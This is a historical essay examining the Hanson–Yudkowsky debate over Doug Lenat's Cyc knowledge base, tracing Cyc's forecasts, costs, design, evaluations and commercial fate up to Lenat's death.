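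*Truly Part Of You* illustrates the point with beavers. Someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log will recognise the next beaver, whatever it is called, while someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" may not recognise one at all. Yudkowsky saw a danger in telling an AI facts that it could not have learned for itself, because the experience that produces a belief also connects that belief to the senses, to action and to other beliefs.

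Yudkowsky thought many able researchers had overlooked the importance of the machinery because people cannot observe it in themselves. Nobody can feel how well their hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is storing things, or what difference a small fault in it would make. People notice only the knowledge, because it varies from one person to the next, and so they give it all the credit. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he wrote that, without the hidden algorithms, a program is "only a tape recorder playing back human words". He wrote that a small amount of fake knowledge does nothing, and neither does a huge amount entered at huge expense. This contradicts Lenat's plan, because Lenat expected little from a small knowledge base but a great deal from one that was large enough.

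Yudkowsky suggested looking at chimpanzees to see what happens when the mental machinery differs. They share about 95% of human DNA and have much the same large-scale brain structure. Someone could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in order, but nobody could explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Yet its mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc, which Yudkowsky thought was nowhere near having the machinery to understand such a fact.

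Hanson answered that computers already do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do. He argued that AI researchers should not limit themselves to what chimpanzees can do, and should start with whatever weak ability is most likely to lead to stronger ones. He added that "surely we just don't know" whether answering encyclopedia questions is the best place to start.

The chimpanzee shows that one can produce the right symbols in the right order without knowing what they mean. But it fits the rest of Yudkowsky's case less well, because a chimpanzee has nearly everything he said Cyc lacked. It sees, acts, and recognises trees and fruit whatever anyone calls them, and it still cannot learn about Paris. Whatever humans have in addition seems to be something other than the senses and experience that Harnad asked for.

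Hanson also argued in the comments that, since nobody knows exactly how to build a baby, people have to collect what knowledge they can without knowing which parts they will need. Yudkowsky's answer is in the lever essay, where he remarked that anyone who tried to raise a fish as a Mormon, or send a lizard to college, would soon appreciate how much inborn machinery it takes to absorb a culture. Children who grow up hearing a mix of languages with no settled grammar develop a language that has one, so they do much more than copy. Lenat had conceded that babies have such machinery, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether facts entered by hand could make up for the missing design.

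### Ten thousand sums

*Artificial Addition*, from November 2007, is about the difference between storing answers and being able to work them out. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which people can add but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators hold a huge table of sums, such as "seven plus six equals thirteen", which experts have entered by hand for numbers from zero to a hundred. Anyone who types in "two hundred plus two hundred" gets an error message. The experts argue about what to do next, but none of them tries to find out what addition is. One thinks that real addition will appear once the table holds enough of the arithmetic that everybody knows. Others want to build a machine that learns from sets of apples or reads sums on the Web, or to wait for faster computers.

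The table would need 10,201 entries, one for each pair of numbers. A child who knows the hundred sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add numbers of any length, and can restore a missing entry by working it out. In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky recommended testing a piece of knowledge by asking whether you could regenerate it if someone deleted it from your mind. If an engineer deleted the assertion that all trees are plants, Cyc could not get it back by looking at trees. Somebody would have to type it in again, unless other assertions implied it.

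The parable is obviously aimed at projects like Cyc, but it is unfair to Cyc in one respect, because Cyc's engine worked out that Tree17 will die without anyone entering that fact. The parable also depends on addition being a special subject, in which one short rule produces every fact, whereas no rule produces the capital of France. A mind that lost that fact would have to look it up or ask, which is how Lenat wanted Cyc to learn in the end. The parable therefore supports Yudkowsky's case only if common sense is more like addition than like a list of capitals, and Hanson thought common sense was mostly a matter of getting many details right. Yudkowsky also put learning from text among the confused proposals, which has aged badly, as *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) admits while praising the parable.

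A commenter named Marcello made a similar argument with a real example, the board game Go. He argued that a string of symbols is not knowledge in itself. A dollar bill is not money on an island where nobody has heard of dollars, and a book of Go problems is knowledge for him only if he can read it, do the exercises and play better afterwards. Hundreds of books could make a motivated reader a strong amateur, but according to Marcello, nobody had written a program that played at that level, although programmers had access to those books. He concluded that information that would be knowledge to a human is easy to get but hard to process in a way that makes it knowledge. He added that the way an AI processes information is its architecture.

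Marcello had also mentioned an unclaimed prize of $1.6 million as evidence of how hard programmers had tried. Another commenter pointed out that the prize was for beating a professional and had expired in 2000. This barely weakens Marcello's point, since a strong Go program would have been worth money anyway. A more serious problem is that Go books are written for human readers, while Lenat's team wrote for a program. The Go example shows that a program may be unable to use what people can use, but it leaves open whether a program could use statements in a language designed for it. Hanson thought such statements would be much easier for a program to use.

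### What the logic leaves out

"The Nature of Logic", which Yudkowsky posted two weeks before "I Heart Cyc", is about what an inference engine contributes. Suppose a database holds the statements that Socrates is human and that all humans are mortal, and prints that Socrates is mortal. Yudkowsky granted that the database did some mental work, but only a tiny amount. A human operator had to notice Socrates, see that he belongs with other humans, and decide that "human" was a category worth having. After the answer appears, the operator has to connect it with the man holding a cup of hemlock, want him to live, and knock the cup out of his hand.

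Yudkowsky pointed to the same gaps in his comment on "I Heart Cyc". Even apart from the empty symbols, he wrote, Cyc lacked a hundred aspects of thought, such as probabilistic reasoning, decision theory (the study of how to choose between actions when their outcomes are uncertain), sensing and acting. In the story of Socrates, the operator sees, judges what is likely, chooses and acts, and the database does none of this. He therefore could not understand how anyone could call Cyc a project to build general intelligence. Hanson saw Cyc's focus on answering questions as a choice about where to start.

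Yudkowsky also thought that logic was the wrong mathematics for everyday facts. It suits computer chips, where each transistor is clearly on or off and an engineer may want to prove that a circuit multiplies correctly. If every premise is true, a million-step proof is as safe as a one-step proof. But suppose each step relies on a new premise that holds 999 times in 1,000. The conclusion is about 99% safe after ten steps, about 37% safe after a thousand, and worthless after a million. Most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default, so it could not rely on very long chains of them.

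Everyday reasoning also involves changing one's mind. Suppose that each day there is one chance in 1,000 of a burglary and one in 1,000 of an earthquake, and that either will set off the alarm and nothing else will. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary rises to about 50%. If the owner then learns of an earthquake, it falls back to 0.1%, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Ordinary logic cannot do this, since a new premise never cancels a conclusion that follows from the old ones. Researchers tried to fix this with "nonmonotonic" logics, which let a program withdraw conclusions. Yudkowsky thought these fixes were messy and that Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached, handle such cases much better.

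This is his best argument against Cyc's particular design, but it does not show that the knowledge was fake. Someone could keep the statement that earthquakes set off alarms and attach a probability to it, which is the kind of translation Hanson expected other projects to make.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Yudkowsky also blames Eurisko's failure on missing knowledge, though of a different kind from the knowledge Lenat went on to collect. He thought Eurisko lacked insight into the structure of the space it was searching. His example of an insight was calculus, with which a wide range of problems take much less work to solve. To find the number *x* that makes *x*(20 − *x*) as large as possible without calculus, one can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compare the results. With calculus, one sets the slope, 20 − 2*x*, to zero and finds that *x* is 10, and the same method works for many other problems.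 Natural selection has no insights in this sense and repeatedly tries small changes to what it already has.

Eurisko changed its own rules in much the same way, with no general understanding of what makes one rule of thumb better than another. On Yudkowsky's account, telling Eurisko that people sleep at night would not have helped it much. A million such facts would not have changed how it looked for improvements, and the improvements would still have become harder to find.

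The line between facts and insights is not always clear. The rules people gave the chemistry program Dendral described the structure of the space it was searching, so they served as insights, though only within chemistry. Lenat also thought that broad knowledge could help a program decide where to look, for example when it compares medicine with warfare. Yudkowsky wrote in *Artificial Addition* that to get insights, researchers have to learn everything they can about a problem and study it from many angles, perhaps for years. Lenat could have agreed and pointed out that Eurisko had known very little. Yudkowsky would have had to reply that the researchers' brains, with all their hidden algorithms, were doing something with those facts that Eurisko could not have done, but nobody had tested this by giving Eurisko the facts.

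## What had Cyc shown by 2008?

By December 2008 people had been working on Cyc for twenty-four years, and Lenat had made enough predictions with dates for anyone to check them against what had happened. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the computer scientist Yuxi Liu collected most of these predictions from papers, interviews and archived web pages, and concluded that the project had failed. Nearly all the figures for Cyc's size and cost, however, come from Lenat and his company, Cycorp.

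### Four hundred articles

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues described a plan to fill Cyc's knowledge base by carefully encoding about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The first was a three-sentence article about coke, the fuel. They entered what it said, such as that coke is hard, grey and porous. Then they wrote down what its author had expected readers to know already: half a lump of coke is still coke, a fuel stores energy and gets used up, and nobody would turn coal into coke unless coke were worth more. They were surprised by how much of this was about economics and people's motives. They also collected questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer, and if Cyc got one wrong they added whatever was missing.

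Cyc's developers stored each fact at the most general level they could. Nearly everything they had written about irrigation turned out to be true of transporting things in general, so the entries for evaporation, clouds and rain then took little work.

They expected the 400 articles to supply about half of the common sense the whole encyclopedia relies on. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 less-trained people would add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing. Someone entering Britannia metal, for example, would copy the entry for pewter and change what was different. Most articles were one paragraph long, so at one paragraph per person per day, the job would take about 150 person-years.

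In the autumn of 1985, each new article Lenat and colleagues represented still needed dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that after the first few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. If it did not, they said, they would have to find another way of organising the knowledge. If they could not represent one example of every type of article within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project".

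Liu calculates from these numbers that they expected the finished Cyc to hold about 50,000 concepts. It had that many by about 1990, along with about a million assertions, but by then Lenat thought this was only 0.1% of common sense. He had decided that his team should now enter what an encyclopedia leaves out because everyone knows it, instead of what it contains. He thought Cyc would need 10% to 50% of common sense before it could learn by reading. That was at least a hundred times what it had, and he expected to get there by 1995.

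### The date for reading

Lenat's forecasts changed several times after that. The table gives the figures and dates that Liu collected.

| Date | Size or cost | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 400 articles planned by 1988, 30,000 by 1993 | Other AI programs would start to use Cyc in the mid-1990s |
| About 1990 | 1 million assertions, 50,000 concepts | Learning by reading from 1995; a computer without Cyc unthinkable by about 2000 |
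| 1995 | 1 million assertions, 100,000 concepts, 100 person-years | Reading and making discoveries within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 10 million assertions added by the public in 2002; as much knowledge as a typical person by 2007; everything humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2005 | Half of revenue from the US government | Two more decades, perhaps, before Cyc lay beneath most software |

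Cyc had the same number of assertions in 1995 as in 1990 because its engineers had switched to a richer logical language and re-entered the knowledge. Lenat later said the project had run into about 150 technical obstacles and overcome them all by 1990. If so, unsolved design problems are a less plausible explanation for slow progress after 1990.

The forecast for 2001 depended on volunteers. Lenat drew the journalist Clive Thompson a curve that rose gently from 1985 to 2000, while his staff typed in knowledge, and then shot up as thousands or millions of people joined in over the internet. Liu found only one attempt to collect knowledge from the public in this way, a game called FACTory that appeared in 2005 and never got past its test version. Players marked statements as true, false, meaningless or "don't know", and scored points for agreeing with the majority. Lenat said some played for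 50 hours a month, but Liu could not find out how much knowledge the game produced.

These missed dates are good evidence that Lenat was a poor forecaster of his own project. They are weaker evidence against his theory of learning, because he had always said that learning would speed up only when the knowledge base was big enough. In 1991 he hoped to reach that point at about 10 million facts. Ten years later Cyc had 1.5 million assertions, so he could still say that nobody had tried the experiment. But he kept moving the threshold, which weakens this defence. Between 1985 and 1990 the number of concepts he thought necessary rose from roughly 50,000 to a million.

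Lack of money caused part of the delay. Cycorp won its first large government contract in 1996, and Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of its funding pushed the project in the direction it needed to go. The rest paid for things customers wanted.

### What an assertion is worth

Cyc had cost about $60 million by 2002, of which $25 million came from the US military. This was more than the $50 million that Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought would be enough. Liu finds that a person-year cost Cycorp about $100,000 throughout, so the total comes to roughly 600 person-years. That is four times the estimate for the whole encyclopedia, but less than the 1,000 to 3,000 person-years that the Stanford meeting had expected. With 1.5 million assertions, the cost was about $40 per assertion.

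That price means little, because the number of assertions is a bad measure of knowledge. Suppose Cyc's knowledge base covered a billion individual people and animals. Its engineers could enter a separate assertion for every pair, such as that Mickey Mouse is not Abraham Lincoln and that he is not Bullwinkle the Moose, which would take about 10^18 assertions. Or they could enter some 10,000 assertions about how biologists classify living things, plus a rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to lie inside the other. Cyc could then infer that no mouse is a moose. Cyc's engineers preferred the short version, so improving the knowledge base often made it smaller.

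This makes it hard to compare one year with another. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list reply to a *Los Angeles Times* profile of Lenat, puts Cyc at 1.4 million assertions, three times as many as in 1994. That implies just under half a million in 1994, but Lenat reported a million in 1995. According to the reply, the engineers had removed redundant entries shortly before the 1994 count, cutting the knowledge base to a quarter of its size.

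Assertions also differ in how hard they are to produce. Lenat later estimated that one general rule took about 80 minutes to write and test. But a lightly trained intelligence specialist could add up to 100 assertions an hour to the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp built for the US government between 2004 and 2008. A typical assertion gave the year a group was founded. The finished database held more than 200,000 assertions, covering over 2,000 people and 6,500 attacks. It was a real product, but a rule such as "people can't be in two places at once" is probably more useful for building common sense than thousands of founding dates.

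### Vampires

Any store of what people believe will contain contradictions. *CYC: Building HAL* (Stoffer 2000), a student paper from the University of New Mexico, gives the example that Dracula is a vampire and that vampires don't exist. Most people accept both statements. But in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an engine that used both could "prove" that Tree17 is the president of France.

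Cyc's engineers solved this by dividing the knowledge base into contexts, which they called *microtheories*. An assertion holds only in its own context and in the contexts that inherit from it. In simplified form, with made-up names for the contexts, and with *ist* meaning "is true in":

```
(ist RealWorldMt     (not (thereExists ?X (isa ?X Vampire))))
(ist DraculaStoryMt  (isa Dracula Vampire))
```

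Cyc can answer that Dracula is a vampire in the context of the story and that there are no vampires in the real-world context. Each context has to be consistent, but the knowledge base as a whole does not. Both contexts can inherit from a third that holds the ordinary facts about sleep, night and death, so nobody has to enter them twice.

Contexts were useful for much more than fiction. "Ronald Reagan is president" is true in the United States in 1985 and false in most other places and years. In a 1998 technical report, Lenat listed twelve ways in which contexts can differ, including time, place, culture and topic. But contexts made extra work for whoever entered the facts. A 2010 study of ResearchCyc, the version that Cycorp gave to academics, found more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and reported that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes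 to pick the right one.

This complicates Hanson's picture of content as modular. One can add a fact to Cyc without rewriting the others, as he said, but somebody has to decide where in this structure the new fact is true. A project importing that fact would also have to import much of the structure, or lose the information about where the fact holds.

### A thousand specialists

Cyc's other difficulty was speed. A language rich enough for everyday thought allows so many inferences that no program can reliably find every conclusion that follows. Lenat kept the rich language and accepted that Cyc would miss some answers. But even finding the answers it could reach might take far too long, because a general engine has to search a huge number of rules at every step for the ones that apply.

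His engineers therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, each of which handles one kind of problem quickly. Tree17 shows how this works. To find out whether it will die, the general engine applies the rule about collections twice. If the chain had twenty links it would have to do so twenty times, and each time it would have to pick this rule out from all the others. A special reasoner works out in advance every collection that lies above each collection and keeps the lists:

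```
Tree:   Plant, MortalThing
Plant:  MortalThing
```

It then looks only once in the list for Tree, however long the chain is. Other reasoners are much narrower, and one only balances chemical equations. The reasoners share a common space, known as a blackboard. When one of them can simplify a problem there, it posts the result, and the others start again from the simpler problem.

Cyc had two such reasoners in 1986, 20 by 1990 and 1,097 by 2007. A few other modules selected which to try. Lenat said much later that by 2007 the most general engine was so slow that Cyc ran faster with it switched off.

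This growth can support either Hanson or Yudkowsky, depending on whose terms one applies. Each reasoner is a small part that engineers can add without disturbing the rest, so by Hanson's definition the reasoners are content, and Cyc improved by adding more of it. But the list of collections above each collection is also a small case of what Yudkowsky called insight, since it uses the structure of the problem to avoid a search. That insight came from the programmers, who noticed where Cyc was slow and wrote a shortcut, much as Lenat had spent his mornings tidying up Eurisko's output.

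### Pratt's questions

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project with a long list of questions, to judge Cyc by its answers. Stoffer gives a few of them. In one, Tom is 3 inches taller than Dick, Dick is 2 inches taller than Harry, and Cyc has to work out how much taller Tom is than Harry. Cyc also has to say whether Tom could be taller than himself, or shorter than Dick.

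People answer these questions easily. A program needs to know that nothing is taller than itself, that if one thing is taller than another the reverse is false, and that differences in height add up, which makes Tom 5 inches taller than Harry. These facts are about order and number, and they would pass Yudkowsky's renaming test because the sum is the same whatever one calls Tom or tallness. The questions were therefore about the part of common sense that ought to suit Cyc best.

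Pratt never got to ask his questions. The demonstrations his hosts showed him convinced him that Cyc was unstable and worked only within a narrow range. He thought they were impressive as an experiment in AI and blamed part of his disappointment on having expected too much. The writer of the mailing-list reply, who had read Pratt's report, thought that Cyc covered less than a third of what Lenat's accounts had led Pratt to expect, and doubted that tripling the number of assertions since then would have made much difference. Stanford Magazine later called Pratt one of the few independent experts to have questioned Cyc, and he told the magazine that neither its knowledge nor its reasoning had lived up to the claims made for it.

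This evidence is weak because it comes from one visitor's short session, without scores, fourteen years before the debate. It matters mainly because there is so little else like it. In the 2000s Lenat liked to point out that Cyc could answer whether the Space Needle was taller than the Eiffel Tower, while Google could only find pages giving their heights. The question is much like Pratt's, and Cyc may well have been able to answer his by then. But Lenat chose the questions for his own talks, so they were a much easier test than an outsider's list.

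### Government contracts and a chemistry exam

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried out Cyc in two programmes. High Performance Knowledge Bases ran from 1997 to 1999 and looked for ways to build large knowledge bases quickly. The teams worked on military problems, such as how a force could get past a destroyed bridge. Rapid Knowledge Formation, from 2000 to 2004, focused on who enters the knowledge. Cycorp built a system called KRAKEN, which was meant to let subject experts enter what they knew without any training in logic. Both programmes compared ways of building knowledge bases for particular subjects. Neither could settle whether general common sense enables a machine to learn, because the engineers and experts added the knowledge that each task needed.

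Project Halo was a cleaner test. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could teach science, and in 2003 his company paid three teams to try a first step towards it. Cycorp received about $0.7 million. The other teams were from SRI, a research institute in California, and Ontoprise, a German software company. Each team had to encode the same 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, an exam American pupils take for university credit. Its program then had to answer exam questions the team had not seen, and explain its answers. The organisers reported that all three programs did about as well as the median human candidate.

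That was a respectable result, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that hand-entered knowledge is always fake. A program that can work out from a formula how much of a substance a reaction will produce would get the same answer if every element had a random name. But SRI's and Ontoprise's programs did comparably well with nothing like Cyc's store of common sense. So the exam shows that a small team can turn part of a textbook into a working program, as Feigenbaum's group had already shown with Dendral. It is no evidence that knowing about sleep, parents and daughters helps with chemistry.

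An American news magazine reported in 2003 that Cyc had suggested terrorists might send anthrax through the mail, six months before somebody did. Cyc had also suggested that al-Qaeda might attack the Hoover Dam with 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives. To judge the anthrax prediction, one would need to know how many other attacks Cyc had proposed, and how many were as far-fetched as the dolphin attack.

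Businesses also paid for Cyc. The drug company Glaxo used it to match up lists of hundreds of thousands of pharmaceutical terms that varied between countries and departments. Lenat and Guha had predicted this kind of useful work. In the 1993 article Hanson quoted, they wrote that the most promising short-term uses were "mundane" ones, such as smarter spreadsheets and better access to databases, and not what people traditionally thought of as AI.

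### Reading before 2009

Lenat's plan depended on reading, so the best measure of progress by 2008 is how well Cyc could read. Lenat (1995) gave examples to show why reading takes common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If the sentence ends "because they advocated violence", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know what police and demonstrators usually want. Lenat thought that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases.

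In 1994 Guha and Lenat reported that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*, and could translate most of those into its own language if it already knew all the proper names. These figures made Cyc seem closer to reading than it was, because analysing a sentence's grammar is much easier than adding a correct new fact to the knowledge base, and newspapers contain many proper names.

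In the 2000s Cycorp used several methods at once to interpret text. The quickest looked for patterns. When Cyc found a phrase such as "A was involved in kidnapping B", it recorded A as the perpetrator and B as the victim. It used a template to interpret "the heart of" followed by a city as the city's downtown. A slower method analysed the whole sentence, then worked out its meaning from the meanings of its parts.

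Cycorp's engineers also tried to fill gaps in Cyc's knowledge from the web. They turned a statement with a blank in it into English phrases and searched for pages that completed them. A program then translated the results into Cyc's language and discarded any that conflicted with what Cyc already held. In 2006 the engineers reported that human reviewers judged about 50% of the resulting statements correct. By 2008 Cyc also had a Twitter account, which posted things it had just learned and asked readers whether they were true.

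At a yield of 50%, a person has to check two statements for every one worth keeping. That may take less work than typing statements in by hand, but if Cyc kept everything, it would soon be full of errors and would rely on them in later reading. So Cyc still depended on human labour at the stage where Lenat had expected it to take over.

Cycorp could reply that these were early attempts, and that checking against Cyc's existing knowledge was a real use of common sense. The second point has some force, because a program with no knowledge could not have rejected anything as implausible. But Lenat claimed that learning gets easier the more a system knows, and a single figure of 50% cannot show that. Cycorp would have had to repeat the search with knowledge bases of different sizes and compare the yields.

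### What outsiders could get

For most of its history Cyc was hard to examine. In 1994 a researcher at the University at Buffalo who wanted to use it for interactive fiction wrote online that Cyc was free but required a non-disclosure agreement, and that the consortium had promised to send him forms but never did. *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996) gave an overview, which David Whitten had compiled with help from others on the internet.

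Cycorp released the first version of OpenCyc in spring 2002, with 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts, or about 4% of the assertions that Cyc had at the time. Anyone could use the facts freely, and the program for browsing them and drawing inferences was free too, though without its source code. Lenat planned to release everything eventually, with a delay of 24 to 30 months.

OpenCyc mostly contained Cyc's classification of concepts and left out the rules of thumb. It had the concepts of a person, night and sleep, and classified each, but it lacked the rules that people sleep at night and that they dislike being woken. Such rules made Cyc different from other databases, so anyone who judged Cyc by OpenCyc would have missed most of what Lenat thought valuable. ResearchCyc, which Cycorp released free to research groups in July 2006, had many more of these rules, along with a large dictionary and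 tools for handling English.

OpenCyc's most obvious users were people who wanted to link data across the web. In 2008 Cycorp put a version online for them that other programs could query automatically. Liu searched for applications that used it and found none. Hanson's prediction that serious AI projects would want Cyc's knowledge had therefore already been partly tested when he made it. The test was unfair to him in one respect, because projects could get only the least important part of that knowledge for free.

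### What a reader could have known in December 2008

Anyone who looked in December 2008 could have learned that Lenat had missed his target dates for Cyc to learn by reading, and that a person still had to check what Cyc took from the web. Pratt's report and his unused questions were online, as was a talk Lenat gave at Google in 2006, in which Cyc named Phoenix as the American city most vulnerable to an anthrax attack in summer and printed its reasons. In a 2008 article in *AI Magazine*, Lenat repeated his earlier explanation of why discovery programs stop making progress.

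In 2008 a reader could still download OpenCyc and read Cycorp's handbook for the people who entered knowledge. Liu noticed that between 2014 and 2016 Cycorp took most of its public documentation off the web, including the handbook, tutorials and lists of vocabulary.

Nobody outside Cycorp could have said how much common sense Cyc contained. The computer scientists Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to this kind of AI, wrote in 2015 that Cyc had published "astonishingly little" in its first fifteen years and only somewhat more since about 2002. They could not tell how much of the knowledge base was common sense and how much was specialised material for customers, on subjects such as medical records or terrorism. Several organisations had evaluated Cyc privately, but none of the results were public. In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Davis suggested that Cycorp could greatly improve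 its reputation by designing a task and showing Cyc doing it well.

Hanson praised the size, scope and integration of the knowledge base. The size was published, but the evidence for scope and integration was largely Cycorp's word. Yudkowsky objected to the kind of thing Cyc's assertions were, so he could make his case from a few printed examples, but he had no public test scores to show that Cyc failed where he expected it to. Research groups had been able to get ResearchCyc for more than two years by the time of the debate, and any of them could have tested it on Pratt's question about Tom, Dick and Harry.

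## What became of Cyc, and how fair was each to its record?

Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in August 2023, almost fifteen years after the debate. By then his company, Cycorp, had stopped giving any part of Cyc away and relied on paying customers. Lenat had also declared the knowledge base more or less finished, so people could finally check whether it would do what he had promised.

### The end of the free versions

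OpenCyc, the free version, grew from 60,000 facts in 2002 to about 2.1 million in its fourth and last release, in June 2012, but most of those facts still only classified concepts. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc around March 2017, explaining that people had begun to mistake the fragment for Cyc itself. ResearchCyc, the fuller version for universities, disappeared around 2019, and Liu could find no announcement of its withdrawal.

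The efforts to involve the public had ended earlier. The Twitter account that asked readers whether Cyc's new facts were true stopped in 2011 after 15,764 posts. A non-profit foundation that Cycorp had set up to promote OpenCyc showed a mock-up of an encyclopedia combining Cyc with Wikipedia. It announced that a test version was close but never released one.

In 2015 Lenat estimated that Cyc had 95% of the knowledge it needed before it could learn for itself. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) quotes him on the "doneness of Cyc", by which he meant that most of what remained to add was specialized knowledge in fields such as finance or cancer medicine. A new company called Lucid would sell Cyc.

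Lenat could therefore no longer explain his missed dates by saying that Cyc held too little. It was well past the 10 million facts he had named in 1991, with 15 million assertions in 2015, about 24.5 million in 2017 and about 30 million in 2022. Cycorp's staff were still checking each new assertion by hand.

### Hospitals and banks

Cycorp mostly sold expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to problems in one field. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp's speaker called the company the last large one of its kind still in business.

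Its best-documented customer is the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital. From 2007 the two worked on a program to find patients for medical studies. A researcher could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The program suggested pieces of the request in Cyc's own language, and the researcher clicked on those that matched the intended meaning. Cyc then combined them, searched the hospital's records and gave reasons for its results. In 2019 Lenat said that the work had taken 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer requests had already been there.

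This is the best evidence anyone has offered that Cyc's general knowledge helped with a specialised job. But it comes from Lenat's own talk, and the figure is hard to interpret because many of the assertions may be bookkeeping that any patient database would include, such as that an operation is an event and that events have dates. To show that common sense made a difference, Cycorp would have had to build the same program without it and compare the answers.

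Lenat described another project with the clinic in his last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which he wrote with Gary Marcus and finished a month before his death. Researchers had databases of patients' genomes and diseases, and they could look for mutations that often occur together with a disease. But if they test a million mutations and accept any link that chance would produce one time in a thousand, they will accept about a thousand accidental links. Cyc's job was to look for a causal explanation of each link. In one example, a mutation sits next to a gene, the gene produces a protein, the protein speeds up a reaction, and ten steps later the patient develops osteoporosis early. The same chain implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check in the database.

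This was a sensible use for a program that records its reasons. A conclusion ten uncertain steps away is not very reliable, so it helped to have something else to check. But Lenat and Marcus do not say how many links Cyc explained or how many of its further predictions were right.

Lucid also worked with banks. Its system flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. It relied on the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Lenat had collected this sort of common sense, although a programmer who thought of the rule could easily have added it to an ordinary program. Other customers wanted warning of oil pump breakdowns or wanted to find the causes of faults in computer chip manufacturing.

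People who worked at Cycorp disagree about how much of this was due to Cyc itself. The ones Liu quotes credit the company with solving hard problems in reasoning over very large sets of statements. But one wrote that programmers had hand-written the algorithms behind much of what customers got, sometimes the night before a demonstration, while Lenat believed that Cyc had derived the answers from general principles. Liu also quotes a suspicion that an ordinary modern database could have produced a large part of the results.

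Other former employees wrote about Cyc online after Lenat died. One had spent two summers there as a student and had become convinced the approach would not work, because the reasoning failed completely if a single fact was slightly off. An engineer who wrote much of the early system in the 1980s had grown unhappy with how arbitrary some of the knowledge seemed, but later came to value it again.

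These accounts are hard to check, and Liu calls the ones in the essay unverified rumours. But Lenat and Marcus describe something similar as normal practice. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, Cycorp's staff showed its chain of reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such long reasoning, and often wrote a new special-purpose reasoner based on the answer.

### Lenat's last proposal

Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI would need, such as explaining its answers and revising them when new information arrives. They compare Cyc with the chatbots of early 2023, which they found fluent but unreliable. They write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long within seconds and can give the source of every fact in them. They concede that ChatGPT handled English better than Cyc, and that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough.

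Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two kinds of system. A language model would translate English into Cyc's language, and Cyc would check and repair the result. They had tried this with GPT-3, a model from 2020, on a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked almost right at first, but it represented the date, not a person, as doing the touching. They thought it might still be close enough to be a useful start.

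Liu finds a contradiction here. Lenat had always held that nobody can interpret ordinary English without common sense, and that systems trained only on text have none. If both are true, a language model should be no use as a translator. Lenat could have replied that he wanted only a rough draft and that Cyc would supply the common sense. But Cyc was supposed to start learning for itself at this step, and even after tens of millions of assertions it still needed help.

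*Obituary for Cyc* estimates that the project produced about 30 million assertions and took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat therefore got about as much labour as those at the 1983 Stanford meeting had thought necessary.

Liu could not find a score for Cyc on any public benchmark. Lenat kept citing sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators as a test of real understanding, and researchers have made standard tests out of them, but Cycorp did not publish a result on them. Liu searched the literature for English sentences that Cycorp had translated into Cyc's language and found only four, including "Bill Clinton sleeps" and the sentence that GPT-3 got wrong.

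Cycorp has outlived its founder, Lenat. He said it had always been profitable and had never borrowed money, and that by 2022 it could support itself on corporate customers alone. Liu wrote to the company to ask how big the knowledge base was, who was in charge and whether anyone had tested Cyc on public benchmarks, but got no reply. Cycorp's website was still online in April 2026.

### Was Hanson fair to Cyc?

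Whether Cyc failed depends on the goal it is judged by. Its tools for building expert systems kept a company in business for decades, but outsiders can see no progress from it toward a machine that learns for itself. Ernest Davis wrote in 2016 that most AI researchers considered it an elaborate failure, including many who work on representing knowledge in logic.

Hanson asked whether Cyc's knowledge would be useful, while Yudkowsky asked whether Cyc was on the way to general intelligence. Each also conceded something on the other's question, so the overall outcome is compatible with what both wrote, but some of their particular claims have held up much better than others.

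Hanson called the knowledge base spectacular in its size, scope and integration. It was certainly very large for something entered by hand, but the published figures are inconsistent. According to Lenat and Marcus, almost all of its tens of millions of assertions are general rules of thumb. At Lenat's estimate of 80 minutes per rule, 30 million rules would take 40 million hours, or about 20,000 person-years, ten times what the project used.

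Part of the explanation may be that assertions became much cheaper. The average cost was about $40 in 2001 but is under $7 over the whole project, and Liu estimates that assertions added after 2015 cost only about 70 cents each. By then Cycorp was probably entering large amounts of simple material for customers, much of which the customers already had in writing. At Cycorp's labour costs, 70 cents pays for less than a minute of someone's time, and nobody can write and test a general rule that fast. It is also possible, though less likely, that each new fact came to take less work, as Lenat had predicted.

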